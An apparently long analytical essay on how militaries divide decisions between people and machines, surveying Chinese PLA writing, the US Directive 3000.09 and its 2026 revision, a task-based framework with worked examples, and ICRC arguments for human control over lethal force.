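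Only the final stage is directly about who decides, while the earlier stages concern the balance between crewed and uncrewed forces. Wu Mingxi's *Intelligent Warfare* includes as an example the American drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in 2020. Although the aircraft was unmanned, the operation was human-led because the US president ordered the attack and a crew controlled the drone remotely.

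The stages also describe technical progress over time. This progress affects which modes an army can use, but it does not set a rule for choosing among them by conflict intensity. Even in a world war, an army has good reason to keep people in charge if its drones cannot yet find targets reliably. An army at the final stage could still require an officer to approve every shot on a peacekeeping patrol.

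This literature treats tempo mostly as another historical trend. PLA Daily (2021), the army's newspaper, put the time needed to observe, orient, decide and act at about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. It described drone strikes in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020 as almost immediate. But the Gulf War involved far larger forces than the Afghan campaign of 2001, so the times track how new the equipment was more closely than the scale of the war. The figures may also measure different things, such as the time to plan a day of air strikes and the time to fire from a drone that has already found its target.

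### Different authority at different levels

Yuan Yun and colleagues at the PLA's Academy of Military Science come closer to linking machine control to the situation. In a 2019 article that Iida summarises, they divide command into three levels.

| Level | Typical decisions | Role of AI | Role of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics | Selecting targets and permitting attacks | Central, with command authority in air, missile and network defence | Direct command when a case is politically sensitive, has a special objective or occurs in complex surroundings |
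| Campaign | Planning operations, assigning tasks, selecting targets and allocating resources | Takes over part of the authority | Keep the rest |
| Strategy | Personnel, when to start and end combat, and control of weapons that can cause mass casualties | Assists only | Keep the final decision, even if AI improves rapidly |

Yuan and colleagues would delegate control to machines at the tactical level because they think people react too slowly. They would let a machine permit some attacks but insist that people decide when the war starts and ends, whereas the usual Western concern is with the decision to fire.

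The scheme implies that intensity indirectly affects the division of control. A large war involves many more air raids and missile salvos than a border patrol, so machines would make a greater share of all decisions even if the rules at each level stayed the same. In a crisis, a single shot at a foreign ship could be so politically sensitive that a person should order it. The exception for complex surroundings is harder to apply because large-scale combat is nearly always complex. The exception would return most tactical decisions to people if it were read broadly.

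### Sorting decisions by uncertainty

*Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making*, a 2025 Chinese review that also covers medicine and driving, divides control by the nature of the task instead of the level of command. It recommends human-dominated decisions for open-ended tasks with high uncertainty. People define the problem, set the goals and choose the approach, and machines support them.

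Machine-dominated decisions suit tasks with less uncertainty, few outside influences and a fairly fixed procedure, such as allocating resources or scheduling production. People step in only when the situation becomes complicated. Collaborative decisions suit tasks where the strengths of people and machines complement each other. One example is transport planning, where the future is uncertain but people have well-developed methods and still need machines at important points.

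The reviewers reason that machines calculate quickly and analyse large amounts of data, while people understand context and can judge unstructured or ethically difficult problems. Current AI also needs a lot of data, is hard to interpret and sometimes produces false output. They therefore conclude that these joint systems cannot yet operate independently where safety is critical. For weapons, that would rule out the version of the machine-dominated type with the least human involvement.

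Sorting tasks by uncertainty can give different results from sorting them by intensity. Scheduling supply trucks in peacetime is a good candidate for machine control, even though there may be no hurry. Working out what an enemy government wants after the first week of a large war is a task for people, however fast the fighting. Missile defence may suit machines by either measure.

The review presents these types as a framework and does not test them in combat. All eight systems in its table of military applications serve the American armed forces, including the Aegis naval combat system and Palantir's data software, so the table does not show how the PLA divides work between people and machines. The review also defines "on the loop" as giving people and machines equal decision rights, whereas in American usage a person supervises the machine and can intervene. Readers who rely on the translated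 phrase alone could misjudge how much human control a Chinese author intended.

### People, reliability and the Party

The older Maoist principle that people, not weapons, decide wars complicates the forecasts of machine-led war. PLA Daily (2023) repeated it in an article on "people's war", the doctrine of relying on and mobilising the population. According to the article, the forms of people's war change but its essential character does not. The article was not about AI, but writers on intelligentized warfare make the same distinction. In January 2020 the newspaper published an article on what AI leaves unchanged in war and, a week later, another on what it changes. Two authors contributed to both.

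Wang Ronghui, of the army's armoured forces academy, argues that people will remain the "arbiters, designers and commanders of warfare" because machines are products of human wisdom and cannot match human creativity. This principle is compatible with all three modes, because an engineer who designs a weapon and an officer who writes its rules both shape what it does, even if they approve none of its attacks.

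Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), two civilian academics, rejected the claim that AI brings a new generation of war. They called AI an "enabler" that makes informatized forces more effective. They thought some enthusiasts had generalised from AlphaGo, the program that beat the best players of the board game Go, to the command of armies. Neural networks are good at tasks with clear boundaries, explicit rules and measurable values, and strategic problems often have none of these. Jia and Wang added that autonomous swarms still needed decisions from people in crewed units, and that a great power's forces as a whole would keep depending on bases, airfields and command centres.

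Language models have since made AI much more useful for loosely defined tasks, so part of that technical argument is out of date. The point about bases and command centres still holds, because better software does not remove the need for physical facilities such as runways.

Some military writers also worry about reliability. An article in PLA Daily (2020) warned that several AI systems on one battlefield could interfere with each other, and that an enemy could corrupt the data they learn from. It called the pressure to keep up with rivals a prisoner's dilemma. It also warned that human supervision could weaken or disappear at every level from tactics to strategy, and that shorter decision times would make striking first more tempting. Western critics raise similar objections.

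The Party has its own reason to keep people in command. Under Mao's rule that "the Party commands the gun", the PLA answers to the Party, and political officers serve alongside its commanders. Software that started or widened a war without orders would violate that rule. Yuan and colleagues' scheme fits the rule well, since people keep the strategic decisions and the politically sensitive tactical ones. Dong Jianmin's forecast, also in Iida's survey, is harder to reconcile with it because he expects the vertical chain of command from headquarters to field units to become unworkable.

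However, Party control is not clearly a reason to leave lower-level decisions to humans. Leaders who distrust their junior officers might prefer software that applies approved rules exactly, if it works. This is an inference, because the writers Iida surveyed defend human command mainly by citing judgement and creativity.

### Theory, doctrine and fielded forces

Official documents are more cautious than the articles. China's 2015 defence white paper made "informatized local wars" the basis for military planning, and the 2019 edition said only that intelligentized warfare was "on the horizon". Xi Jinping went further at the 2022 Party congress, calling for faster development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces", a phrase that *Dominating the Battlefield* (Zhao and Su, 2024) explains to naval personnel. His call sets a goal for building these forces but does not specify who would approve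 their attacks.

Scholars disagree about how far doctrine has changed. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) argues that the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, published by the National Defense University, made intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict. But a university text, even an influential one, does not bind officers as orders and regulations do. *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization* (Chai and Hsieh, 2024) still treated a change in the PLA's military strategy from informatized to intelligentized war as a possibility.

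The division of command is even less settled. CNA found no official PLA understanding of intelligentized warfare in the period it studied. Iida found neither a consensus on how people and AI should share decisions nor a fixed term for their cooperation. The PLA does not appear to have published a counterpart to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. It may have classified rules, but articles in its newspapers are weak evidence of what those rules say.

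Evidence about forces in service is weaker still. A 2020 article in Taiwan's *Air Force Academic Bimonthly* described the PLA as being at an early stage of observation, exploration and testing. In 2024 Chai and Hsieh, of a Taiwanese defence institute, concluded that China still lagged behind the United States in military AI. *Charging into Battle* (2024), translated by the US Naval War College's China institute (CMSI), profiles a Chinese naval researcher whose team worked with 100 defence research units on combining manned and unmanned systems. The profile is evidence of a large development effort, but it does not show that machines have authority to attack.

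The PLA also displayed uncrewed aircraft, underwater vehicles and ground robots at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. A parade can confirm that a vehicle exists, but not how humans and machines would divide control of it in combat. Western officers who cite "machine-led warfare" as proof that China has already delegated the decision to attack are therefore treating a forecast as a fact. The PLA has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so there is no recent record of large-scale combat to check the forecast against.

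## The case for choosing the mode by task and surroundings

Even some of the Chinese writers who would let machines authorise attacks make an exception for complex surroundings. Others in the debate start from that exception and argue that a conflict's intensity is a poor guide to how much machines should do. They think commanders should choose the mode for each task based on what the task demands and where it takes place.

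Two recent battles show why the mode should depend on the task and surroundings rather than on the intensity of the conflict. In January 2024 a missile from Yemen came within about a mile of the American destroyer USS *Gravely* before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down. The United States was fighting only a limited campaign against the Houthi movement, yet the crew had seconds to react. The violence in Mosul was far heavier, but commanders often had days to decide. A rule that gave machines more control as violence increased would have favoured human approval on the ship and software control in the city, roughly the reverse of what each situation required.

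### Five features of a task

The argument rests on five features, which writers on automation usually raise separately. Time to decide is the time between noticing a problem and the last moment when acting still helps. Difficulty of discrimination depends on how much a lawful target resembles everything else nearby. Reversibility is whether anyone can undo a wrong decision. For example, a headquarters can recall a truck but not a bullet. Predictability of the setting is how closely conditions match those in which engineers tested the machine. Reliability of communications determines whether a distant person can approve, correct or stop what the machine does.

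Short decision times and broken communication links are reasons to give machines more control, although a broken link also makes a machine's mistake harder to stop. Targets that are hard to identify, errors that can't be undone and unfamiliar settings are reasons to keep people in charge.

A simple calculation connects the five. Suppose a machine decides wrongly with probability *m* and a person with probability *p*. A wrong decision does harm *H*, and waiting for the person costs *D* on average. Letting the machine decide does less expected harm when

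(*m* − *p*) × *H* < *D*

Discrimination and predictability mainly affect *m* and *p*, reversibility affects *H*, and time and communications affect *D*. Conflict intensity matters only if it changes one of these quantities.

Suppose a machine is wrong 3 times in 100 and a person is wrong once in 100. On a ship under attack, an error wastes an interceptor, which counts as 1 unit of harm, and waiting for the person adds a 5% chance of losing a ship worth 1,000 units. The machine's extra errors add 0.02 units of expected harm and waiting adds 50, so the machine should decide. In a raid on a house, an error kills a bystander, which counts as 1,000 units, and waiting adds a 5% chance of losing a suspect whose capture is worth 100. The machine's extra errors now add 20 units and waiting adds 5, so the person should decide, even though the error rates are the same.

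These units are invented, and real commanders would argue about them. A more serious problem is that nobody knows *m* in an unfamiliar setting. People who believe a human must decide on the use of force would also reject the trade, whatever the numbers.

Heavy fighting between capable states usually shortens decision times and breaks communication links, so supporters of an intensity rule would be partly right to say that a large war changes most of the features at once. But the effect of heavy fighting on how hard it is to tell civilians from combatants varies, since civilians may flee one town and crowd into the next, and deaths are irreversible at any intensity. Intensity therefore predicts the features that favour machines better than it predicts those that favour people, and a rule based on it would tend to delegate too much.

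### Weapons control statuses

American forces already vary permission to fire according to circumstances. A commander gives each unit a weapons control status, which may differ from one unit to another. Under *weapons hold*, a unit may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under *weapons tight*, it may fire only at targets it has positively identified as hostile. Under *weapons free*, it may fire at any target it has not positively identified as friendly.

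*Machines Under Command*, an opinion essay in the conservative Claremont Institute's magazine The American Mind, proposes extending this system to autonomous weapons. Palmer's air defence plan, described earlier, borrows the same idea to announce a change of control, but the essay goes further and would make the system written doctrine. The responsible commander would set a status for each autonomous weapon. The available statuses would be limited by how hard it is to tell targets apart, with the most permissive ones allowed only where this is simple.

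According to the essay, a weapon could defensibly operate under "tight" or even "free" in a declared war zone in the Taiwan Strait, where civilian traffic would be minimal, warships are large and distinctive, and enemy missiles could outpace any human operator. In central Tehran, fighters and civilians use the same streets, so the same weapon should operate under "hold", with a person authorising each engagement.

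The proposal has two clear advantages. Officers already know the vocabulary, and someone is responsible for each status, so investigators can ask who set it and why. The essay also points out to people who distrust commanders with this power that the same commanders already set the status for human crews.

That comparison leaves out what the crew contributes. When a commander orders "tight", trained people still work out which aircraft are hostile, using radar tracks, transponder codes and flight paths. The status permits them to use an ability they already have. The same order does not improve a machine's sensors or recognition software. If the software mistakes a car ferry for a landing ship, the weapon will attack the ferry under "tight", and its records may show a positive identification.

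A machine that works well in some surroundings can be dangerous in others. For example, a weapon that recognises 95% of enemy warships and mistakes 2% of other vessels for warships might search an area that contains 20 enemy warships.

| Other vessels in the area | Warships it attacks | Other vessels it attacks | Share of attacks on the wrong vessel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 0.2 | 1% |
| 200 | 19 | 4 | 17% |
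| 1,000 | 19 | 20 | 51% |

The weapon and its status are identical in every row. Only the traffic differs.

Much of the essay's argument depends on its claim that traffic would be minimal. In peacetime the Taiwan Strait is one of the busiest shipping lanes in the world. Merchant ships would avoid it in a long war, but not all of them could leave in the first hours, when the pressure to fire would be greatest. The PLA has also practised landings with civilian car ferries, so even if software correctly identified a ferry, that would not show whether it carried tanks or families. Taken literally, "free" would allow the weapon to attack a neutral tanker simply because the tanker was not friendly. The law of war would still protect the tanker, so the commander would need to set further limits.

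The essay also leaves a gap in "hold", which it treats as requiring human authorisation for each engagement, even though its own definition allows a unit under "hold" to fire in self-defence. A soldier understands roughly what self-defence means, but for an uncrewed vehicle someone has to decide in advance whether a radar beam, a thrown stone or a man raising a rifle counts as an attack. Someone also has to decide whether a machine with nobody aboard should kill to protect itself at all.

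A workable version would also require testing before a commander could select "tight" or "free". Testers would have to show that the particular weapon can make the required identification against the expected targets, in similar clutter and against an enemy who uses decoys. The status would expire when conditions moved outside the tested range.

The American testing system may not be ready for a status that depends on current conditions, which is hard to apply safely if nobody monitors how the machine performs in them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten officials said their teams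 had identified risks in operational use, which may only mean that they had looked. More worryingly, three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, and four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten officials are too few to represent the whole programme.

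### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons is closer to this view than to a rule based on conflict intensity. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued it in 2012, and the latest public revision dates from January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Its central requirement is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

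The directive does not define "appropriate" or set a minimum. An officer may exercise judgement by approving each shot, or by choosing a weapon, an area and a time and then letting the weapon operate on its own. Like Britain's "context appropriate", the term allows the form of human control to depend on the task. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* notes that the directive's wording falls far short of the meaningful human control that campaigners seek.

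The directive's limits on time and area are more concrete. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time period, an area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator, and a weapon that has lost its link can only break off. But the directive sets no maximum in hours or square kilometres, so it does not rule out a week-long search over a whole sea if the commander intends one.

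Many autonomous weapons must also pass two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before the weapon enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

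The directive's strongest support for choosing the mode by surroundings is that each approval covers particular uses. A weapon needs a new review if a substantial change in the software, mission, targets, operating environment or expected enemy countermeasures takes it outside what the reviewers approved. Approval for a weapon to seek out warships in open water would therefore not automatically extend to a crowded harbour.

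Its exemptions follow a similar logic. Operator-supervised weapons can skip the senior review if they defend a base or crewed vehicle by intercepting objects in an urgent or overwhelming attack. In such cases there is little time, the place is familiar and the target is equipment. A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt, as are some non-lethal weapons used against equipment.

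Another clause lets the deputy defence secretary waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive never mentions conflict intensity, but such needs are most likely to arise in a major war, so the waiver could loosen the rules as a conflict intensifies.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. It has a category for weapons that select and engage targets without further human input, and a procedure for approving them. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office oversaw the 2023 revision, told reporters at the time that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense reported. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a mistaken claim that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The confusion may come from the rules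 for semi-autonomous weapons, whose targets an operator must select.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security. It required the defence secretary to issue an updated directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year.

No new version of the directive appears to have become public by early December. Just Security still treated the update as pending in late July. The deadlines that Vincent reported for the Autonomous Warfare Command do not include one for the directive. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without announcing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine. The president's memorandum also called for a classified annex, so some of the new rules may stay secret. For now, the 2023 text is the best public guide to the policy.

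The memorandum gives some clues about the direction of change by calling for military AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action. A person on the loop could do this without approving anything beforehand. Robustness includes performing adequately outside the intended operating conditions, which would address the problem of unpredictable settings if testers enforced it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, which Horowitz co-wrote, describes an order to accelerate adoption that also revokes some of the Biden administration's restrictions.

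Outside experts disagree about what a revision should cover. Just Security favours updating the current categories rather than replacing them. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the software linking sensors to weapons should itself count as a weapon system. That would close the apparent gap for programs that only nominate targets. It could also bring much ordinary headquarters software under weapons rules, unless the new definition distinguished programs that select targets from those that only display a map.

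Congress may also act. A Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), though a committee vote does not make them law. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would create a robotics command with authority to run its own operational tests. Putting testers and users together could speed up improvements, but a command under pressure to field many drones would also be judging whether they were ready. Outside testers would therefore still need the power to disagree.

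### Ten kinds of operation

The table applies the five features to ten kinds of operation. The ratings are illustrative judgements about typical cases, and a particular mission could differ on any of them. The supply and breaching examples come from an order of 1 October 2026, in which the acting army secretary told the US Army to speed up work on such systems and field them by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review.

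| Operation and example | Time to decide | Discrimination | Can people undo an error? | Setting | Communications | Suggested mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster relief: software that mapped damaged buildings after Turkey's 2023 earthquakes | Hours | Fairly easy | Often | Unpredictable | Often damaged | Human-led priorities, machine-led mapping |
| Supply: the US Army's planned autonomous resupply boats | Hours | Easy | Usually | Fairly predictable | Variable | Machine-led |
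| Surveillance: Maven, Pentagon software that marks objects in images | Minutes to days | Moderate to hard | Until someone acts on it | Variable | Variable | Hybrid |
| Mine clearance: the US Army's planned breaching systems | Days, or minutes under fire | Moderate | Not if they miss a mine | Fairly predictable | Good on land, poor under water | Hybrid |
| Peacekeeping: unarmed UN surveillance drones | Usually hours | Hard | Rarely, if force is involved | Unpredictable | Usually good | Human-led |
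| Counterinsurgency raid: the 2025 US raid in al-Bab, Syria | Days to plan, seconds inside | Very hard | No | Unpredictable | Usually good | Human-led |
| Missile defence: Patriot batteries | Seconds to minutes | Easy for most missiles, harder for aircraft | Minor harm for missiles, no for aircraft | Fairly predictable | Good within a battery | Hybrid with a veto; machine-led for the fastest missiles |
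| Anti-submarine and naval strike: LRASM, a US missile that can find ships with its own sensors | Minutes to hours | Easy in empty sea, hard near shipping | No | Fairly predictable in open sea | Poor, especially under water | Machine-led in cleared areas, hybrid elsewhere |
| Electronic and cyber defence: software that isolates infected computers | Milliseconds to minutes | Moderate | Usually | Changes quickly | Under attack | Machine-led blocking, human-led retaliation |
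| Urban assault: Ukraine's remotely driven armed robots | Seconds to hours | Very hard | No | Unpredictable | Poor | Human-led force, machine-led scouting |

The suggested modes do not correspond to conflict intensity. Supply and cyber defence can be largely machine-led in peacetime, while an urban assault in a major war remains human-led when the targets are people. Several rows need more than one mode because an operation contains tasks with very different features.

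Mine clearance shows why the type of error matters. A robot that mistakes scrap metal for a mine wastes some time, but a mine it misses may kill someone years later. Machine search is attractive because engineers can set the software to raise many false alarms so that it misses fewer mines, but a person should decide when the ground is safe for farmers. Soldiers who must cross a minefield under artillery fire would reasonably accept a faster and less thorough search.

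Urban assault is the hardest row because its features favour different modes. A robot may have two seconds to react and no radio link, which favours machine control, but it may also face a resident in a dark stairwell, which favours human control. The five features have no agreed weights, so two careful officers could reach different answers. It is often better to change the conditions. The force can send a relay drone to restore the link, wait outside, or use the robot only to open doors and carry cameras. The enemy can also change the conditions, by jamming the relay or moving among civilians, so the choice of mode can't be permanent.

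### Relief supply

Suppose an earthquake has cut off ten villages and an army has driverless trucks to supply them. One truck can visit the ten villages in more than 3.6 million sequences. A computer can search these quickly, and officers have hours to check its plan. Recognising a village or a blocked road is much easier than recognising an insurgent.

Most errors can be corrected. If flour goes to the wrong place, another truck can move it the next day. But a late delivery of insulin can kill, and the plan the program ranks highest may conflict with what people think is fair. For example, the fastest route might serve nine easily reached villages before the remote one where the injured are waiting. Officers and local officials should therefore set the priorities and approve medical deliveries.

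The setting is less predictable than it looks on a map, because bridges may have collapsed and phone masts may be down. A truck that loses contact could continue along its approved route but stop at an unexpected obstacle. It should stop for a crowd even if that makes it late.

Machines therefore lead the routing and driving, while people lead in setting priorities. If the same army later had to supply troops near a front line, attacks on the road would strengthen the case for driverless trucks because fewer drivers would be at risk. The officers would still decide who got scarce ammunition or blood. Any weapon on the trucks would need a separate decision.

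### An urban raid

In July 2025 American forces raided a house in al-Bab, in northern Syria, and killed a senior member of the Islamic State group and his two adult sons. US Central Command reported that three women and three children who were also there were unharmed.

Planners of such a raid may have days to watch a house. Machines can search hours of drone video for arrivals, translate intercepted calls and build a model of the building. Analysts can correct a wrong label if they catch it before the raid, and they usually have time to compare it with other evidence.

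Inside the house, soldiers should decide whether to fire, even though decisions take seconds and speed alone would favour an armed robot. The robot would have to tell a man lifting a pistol from one lifting a phone and recognise a surrender behind a half-open door, and a wrong shot can't be reversed. The rooms, the lighting and the behaviour of frightened people will also differ from those in the robot's tests. The soldiers are present, so they need no radio link to make the decision, and unlike a ship under attack, they can often pull back and wait.

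A small robot could still go in first with a camera, steer itself up the stairs and map the rooms, because a wrong turn does little damage. The raid therefore suits machine-led scouting, with people controlling the use of force. If the suspect left the city alone by car, it would be easier to distinguish the suspect from civilians, but people would still have time to confirm who was in the car. This would strengthen the case for a human-led strike on the road more than the case for machine control.

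### Ship defence

The *Gravely* faced almost the opposite situation. A low-flying missile gives the crew only 30 to 90 seconds to respond, but it is easy to recognise, and a mistaken shot usually does little harm. The radar, computer and gun are all on the ship, so jamming outside radio links does not disconnect them from each other.

These ratings apply to the missile, not to everything that approaches the ship. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. People made that decision, so human approval does not guarantee a correct one. But the case shows that the ratings for discrimination and reversibility change completely when the approaching object may carry passengers.

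A captain could let the computer fire automatically at objects that fly very low and very fast towards the ship, and require an officer's approval for anything higher or slower. The crew could switch automatic fire off whenever a friendly helicopter approached. A person may have time to veto fire at the slower missiles, which makes the arrangement hybrid, but may not have time to do so with the fastest ones. In that case the defence is machine-led within limits that the captain set.

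Slow attack drones fall between these cases. A drone that flies at 50 m/s and appears on radar 20 km away takes 400 seconds to arrive, which gives a person plenty of time to examine it. If 40 arrive together and each approval takes 10 seconds, the approvals use up all of that time. The officer could approve the group after checking a few, or let the computer handle those that come closest. The best mode can therefore change with the number of targets, even when the type of target and the place stay the same.

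### How existing studies assign the modes

Earlier attempts to sort tasks use only some of these features. Metcalfe, Perelman and colleagues use complexity, time and certainty, while the Chinese review of joint decision-making relies mostly on uncertainty. *Human-Machine Teaming 2030-2040* (Adams, Shuford and colleagues, 2023) sorts tasks by warfighting function, the US Army's term for broad areas of work such as intelligence and supply.

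Five students at the US Army War College worked on the study, subtitled *Redefining the Continuum*, from October 2022 to April 2023 to answer a question from the general in charge of Army Futures Command. They argue that a single scale from human to machine control is too simple and use four instead: how socially a system interacts with people, how autonomous it is, how broad its abilities are and how far it takes physical form as a robot. On the autonomy scale, they expect most functions to move from in-the-loop towards on-the-loop control by 2040. They use "likely" for a probability of 56–70% and "highly likely" for 71–85%.

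| Function | Forecast for 2040 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Mostly on the loop, with software agents replacing or assisting many staff officers | 71–85% |
| Intelligence | On the loop, with little change in autonomy | 56–70% |
| Movement and manoeuvre | On the loop, with robots working beside soldiers | 71–85% |
| Supply and maintenance | Much more automation and robotics | 71–85% |
| Fires (artillery and missiles) | Machines rank and attack targets with self-guided munitions | 71–85% |
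| Protection | Mostly on the loop, for physical and cyber defence | 71–85% |

The reasons behind some of these forecasts match the five features. The team expects more autonomy in protection because defence needs a fast response and relatively little human judgement, and it considers supply one of the areas most likely to see early success. The forecast for fires fits a task-based approach less well, because it covers both a strike on a lone warship and a strike on a house full of people.

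The percentages are the team's confidence that armies will adopt these arrangements, not the chance that a machine will choose correctly or that the arrangement is wise. Many of the forecasts also combine several developments. If four independent developments each had an 80% chance, all four would happen only about 41% of the time. The members rated their overall confidence as moderate and acknowledged that they were not experts in the subject. Their scores for the four scales are averages of their own judgements, not results from trials.

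Adams and colleagues focus on function, but they also consider ethics and the level of conflict. They think concerns about ethics and bias are highly likely to keep people in the loop until 2030. They expect the ethical acceptability of later systems to depend on governments' rules and on where a situation falls between cooperation and armed conflict, but they do not specify how much more machine control a war would justify.

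## The case for a human decision on force at every intensity

Adams and colleagues did not say how much more machine control a war would justify. The ICRC, the UN secretary-general and campaigners such as the coalition Stop Killer Robots hold that a person must decide whether to kill in any conflict, from a border skirmish to a world war. They accept machine help with many other tasks, including much of missile defence. They base their position on the law of armed conflict, responsibility for wrongful deaths and the dignity of those attacked. Better software would weaken some of these arguments more than others.

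### The law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict has no exemption for fast or heavy fighting. Its rule of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objects. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target, limit harm to civilians and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

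Autonomous weapons complicate all three because the user doesn't know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) therefore places the legal judgement at activation. The commander must foresee every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and for as long as it is active, and ensure each would be lawful. The ICRC considers this possible only under strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings.

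Distinction is hardest when the targets are people, because their legal status can change within seconds. A fighter who is wounded or surrenders becomes protected, and a civilian who joins the fighting loses protection only while taking part. In an example from the ICRC, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base remains protected if the motive is personal gain, but becomes a lawful target during the theft if the aim is to help the enemy. Both thefts would look the same on camera. States also have no agreed sign of surrender. Some treat a white flag as surrender, while others, including the United States and Canada, treat it as a request to talk.

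Proportionality depends on facts that can change while an autonomous weapon searches for a target. A rocket launcher may stand in an empty field at noon and beside a school at two o'clock, and destroying it may bring little advantage once the enemy has begun to withdraw. A commander who activated the weapon at eleven would have had to consider both possibilities in advance.

Conflict intensity affects how the law applies. A unit under fire can check less than a staff with a week to plan, and destroying a bridge may bring a greater advantage in a major war, which could justify more incidental harm. But on the ICRC's reading, the people who plan, order or carry out an attack must still make the judgement themselves.

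This argument depends partly on what machines can do. The ICRC maintains that nobody can reduce such judgements to numbers in a target profile. That is both a reading of the law and a prediction about what software can't do, and similar predictions have often been wrong.

### Responsibility for wrongful deaths

Suppose a commander activates a weapon against armoured vehicles for six hours, and in the fifth hour it destroys a tractor carrying a farmer's family. The commander did not intend this. The programmers wrote the recognition software years earlier and tested it on different terrain. The manufacturer met its contract, and the weapon cannot stand trial. Criminal law generally punishes people for harm they intended or knowingly risked, so everyone involved may have a good defence. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. The UN human rights office raised concerns about accountability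 before states met in November 2026, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) reject the idea of a responsibility gap. They argue that a chain of human decisions always leads to the deployment of a weapon, so a chain of responsibility always exists. They are right that somebody gave the order. But identifying the people who contributed to a death does not establish that any of them is to blame, and the more people there are, the easier it is for each to blame the others.

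Human decisions don't guarantee accountability either. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, the United States compensated the families but disciplined nobody, though investigators could at least ask the officers what they had seen and why they had fired. A government could close much of the accountability gap for autonomous weapons by holding whoever activates one responsible for all its strikes, which would also give commanders a strong reason to use such weapons sparingly. The responsibility argument therefore supports stricter liability at least as well as it supports a ban.

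### The dignity of those attacked

The argument from dignity is that only a person should decide to kill another person. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) quotes an ICRC expert who said that weapons aimed at people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". In a joint appeal in August 2026, reported by Al-Monitor (2026), the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, warned that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines".

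The argument from dignity is the only one that would still apply to a machine that never made a mistake, so it gives the most direct support to requiring a human decision at every intensity. But it is easy to dispute, because a gunner who shells a map reference never considers the individuals who die there either. Defenders can reply that a person still judged that the people there should be attacked at that time, and could have refused to fire. The gunner's attack does differ from a machine's in this way, but the difference is one of degree.

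The dignity argument would also rule out more attacks than the ICRC's proposal, which would let machines attack tanks and warships with people inside. Those crews would also die because a sensor reading matched a profile. The proposal's distinction between people and equipment makes more sense legally than as a matter of dignity, since a tank is easier to identify than an individual fighter and its legal status changes less often.

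### What the ICRC proposes

The ICRC wants a binding treaty that would:

- prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain;
- prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly;
- restrict all others by type of target, by the duration, scale and area of the operation, and to situations without civilians or civilian objects, and require effective human supervision with timely intervention and deactivation or, where necessary, self-destruction or self-neutralisation.

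The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supplies draft wording for a ban on targeting people and a limit on targets. The ban would cover weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and any others whose target profile represents people. The limit would allow only "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. The limit would exclude a civilian bus carrying soldiers, which is a military objective only by use and may have gone back to carrying civilians before the weapon strikes.

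Applied to some typical cases, the proposal appears to work as follows.

| Use of an autonomous weapon | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A ship's gun fires at missiles over open sea, and an officer can stop it | Permitted |
| A drone searches an empty desert for enemy radars for an hour | Permitted if people can supervise and stop it, and perhaps if it destroys itself on time |
| A battery automatically intercepts missiles over a city | Unclear, because the target is military but civilians are below |
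| A swarm hunts civilian trucks that the enemy uses for supply | Prohibited, because the trucks are military only by use |
| A sentry gun fires at anyone who crosses a line | Prohibited |
| A weapon's software keeps learning after launch | Probably prohibited as unpredictable |

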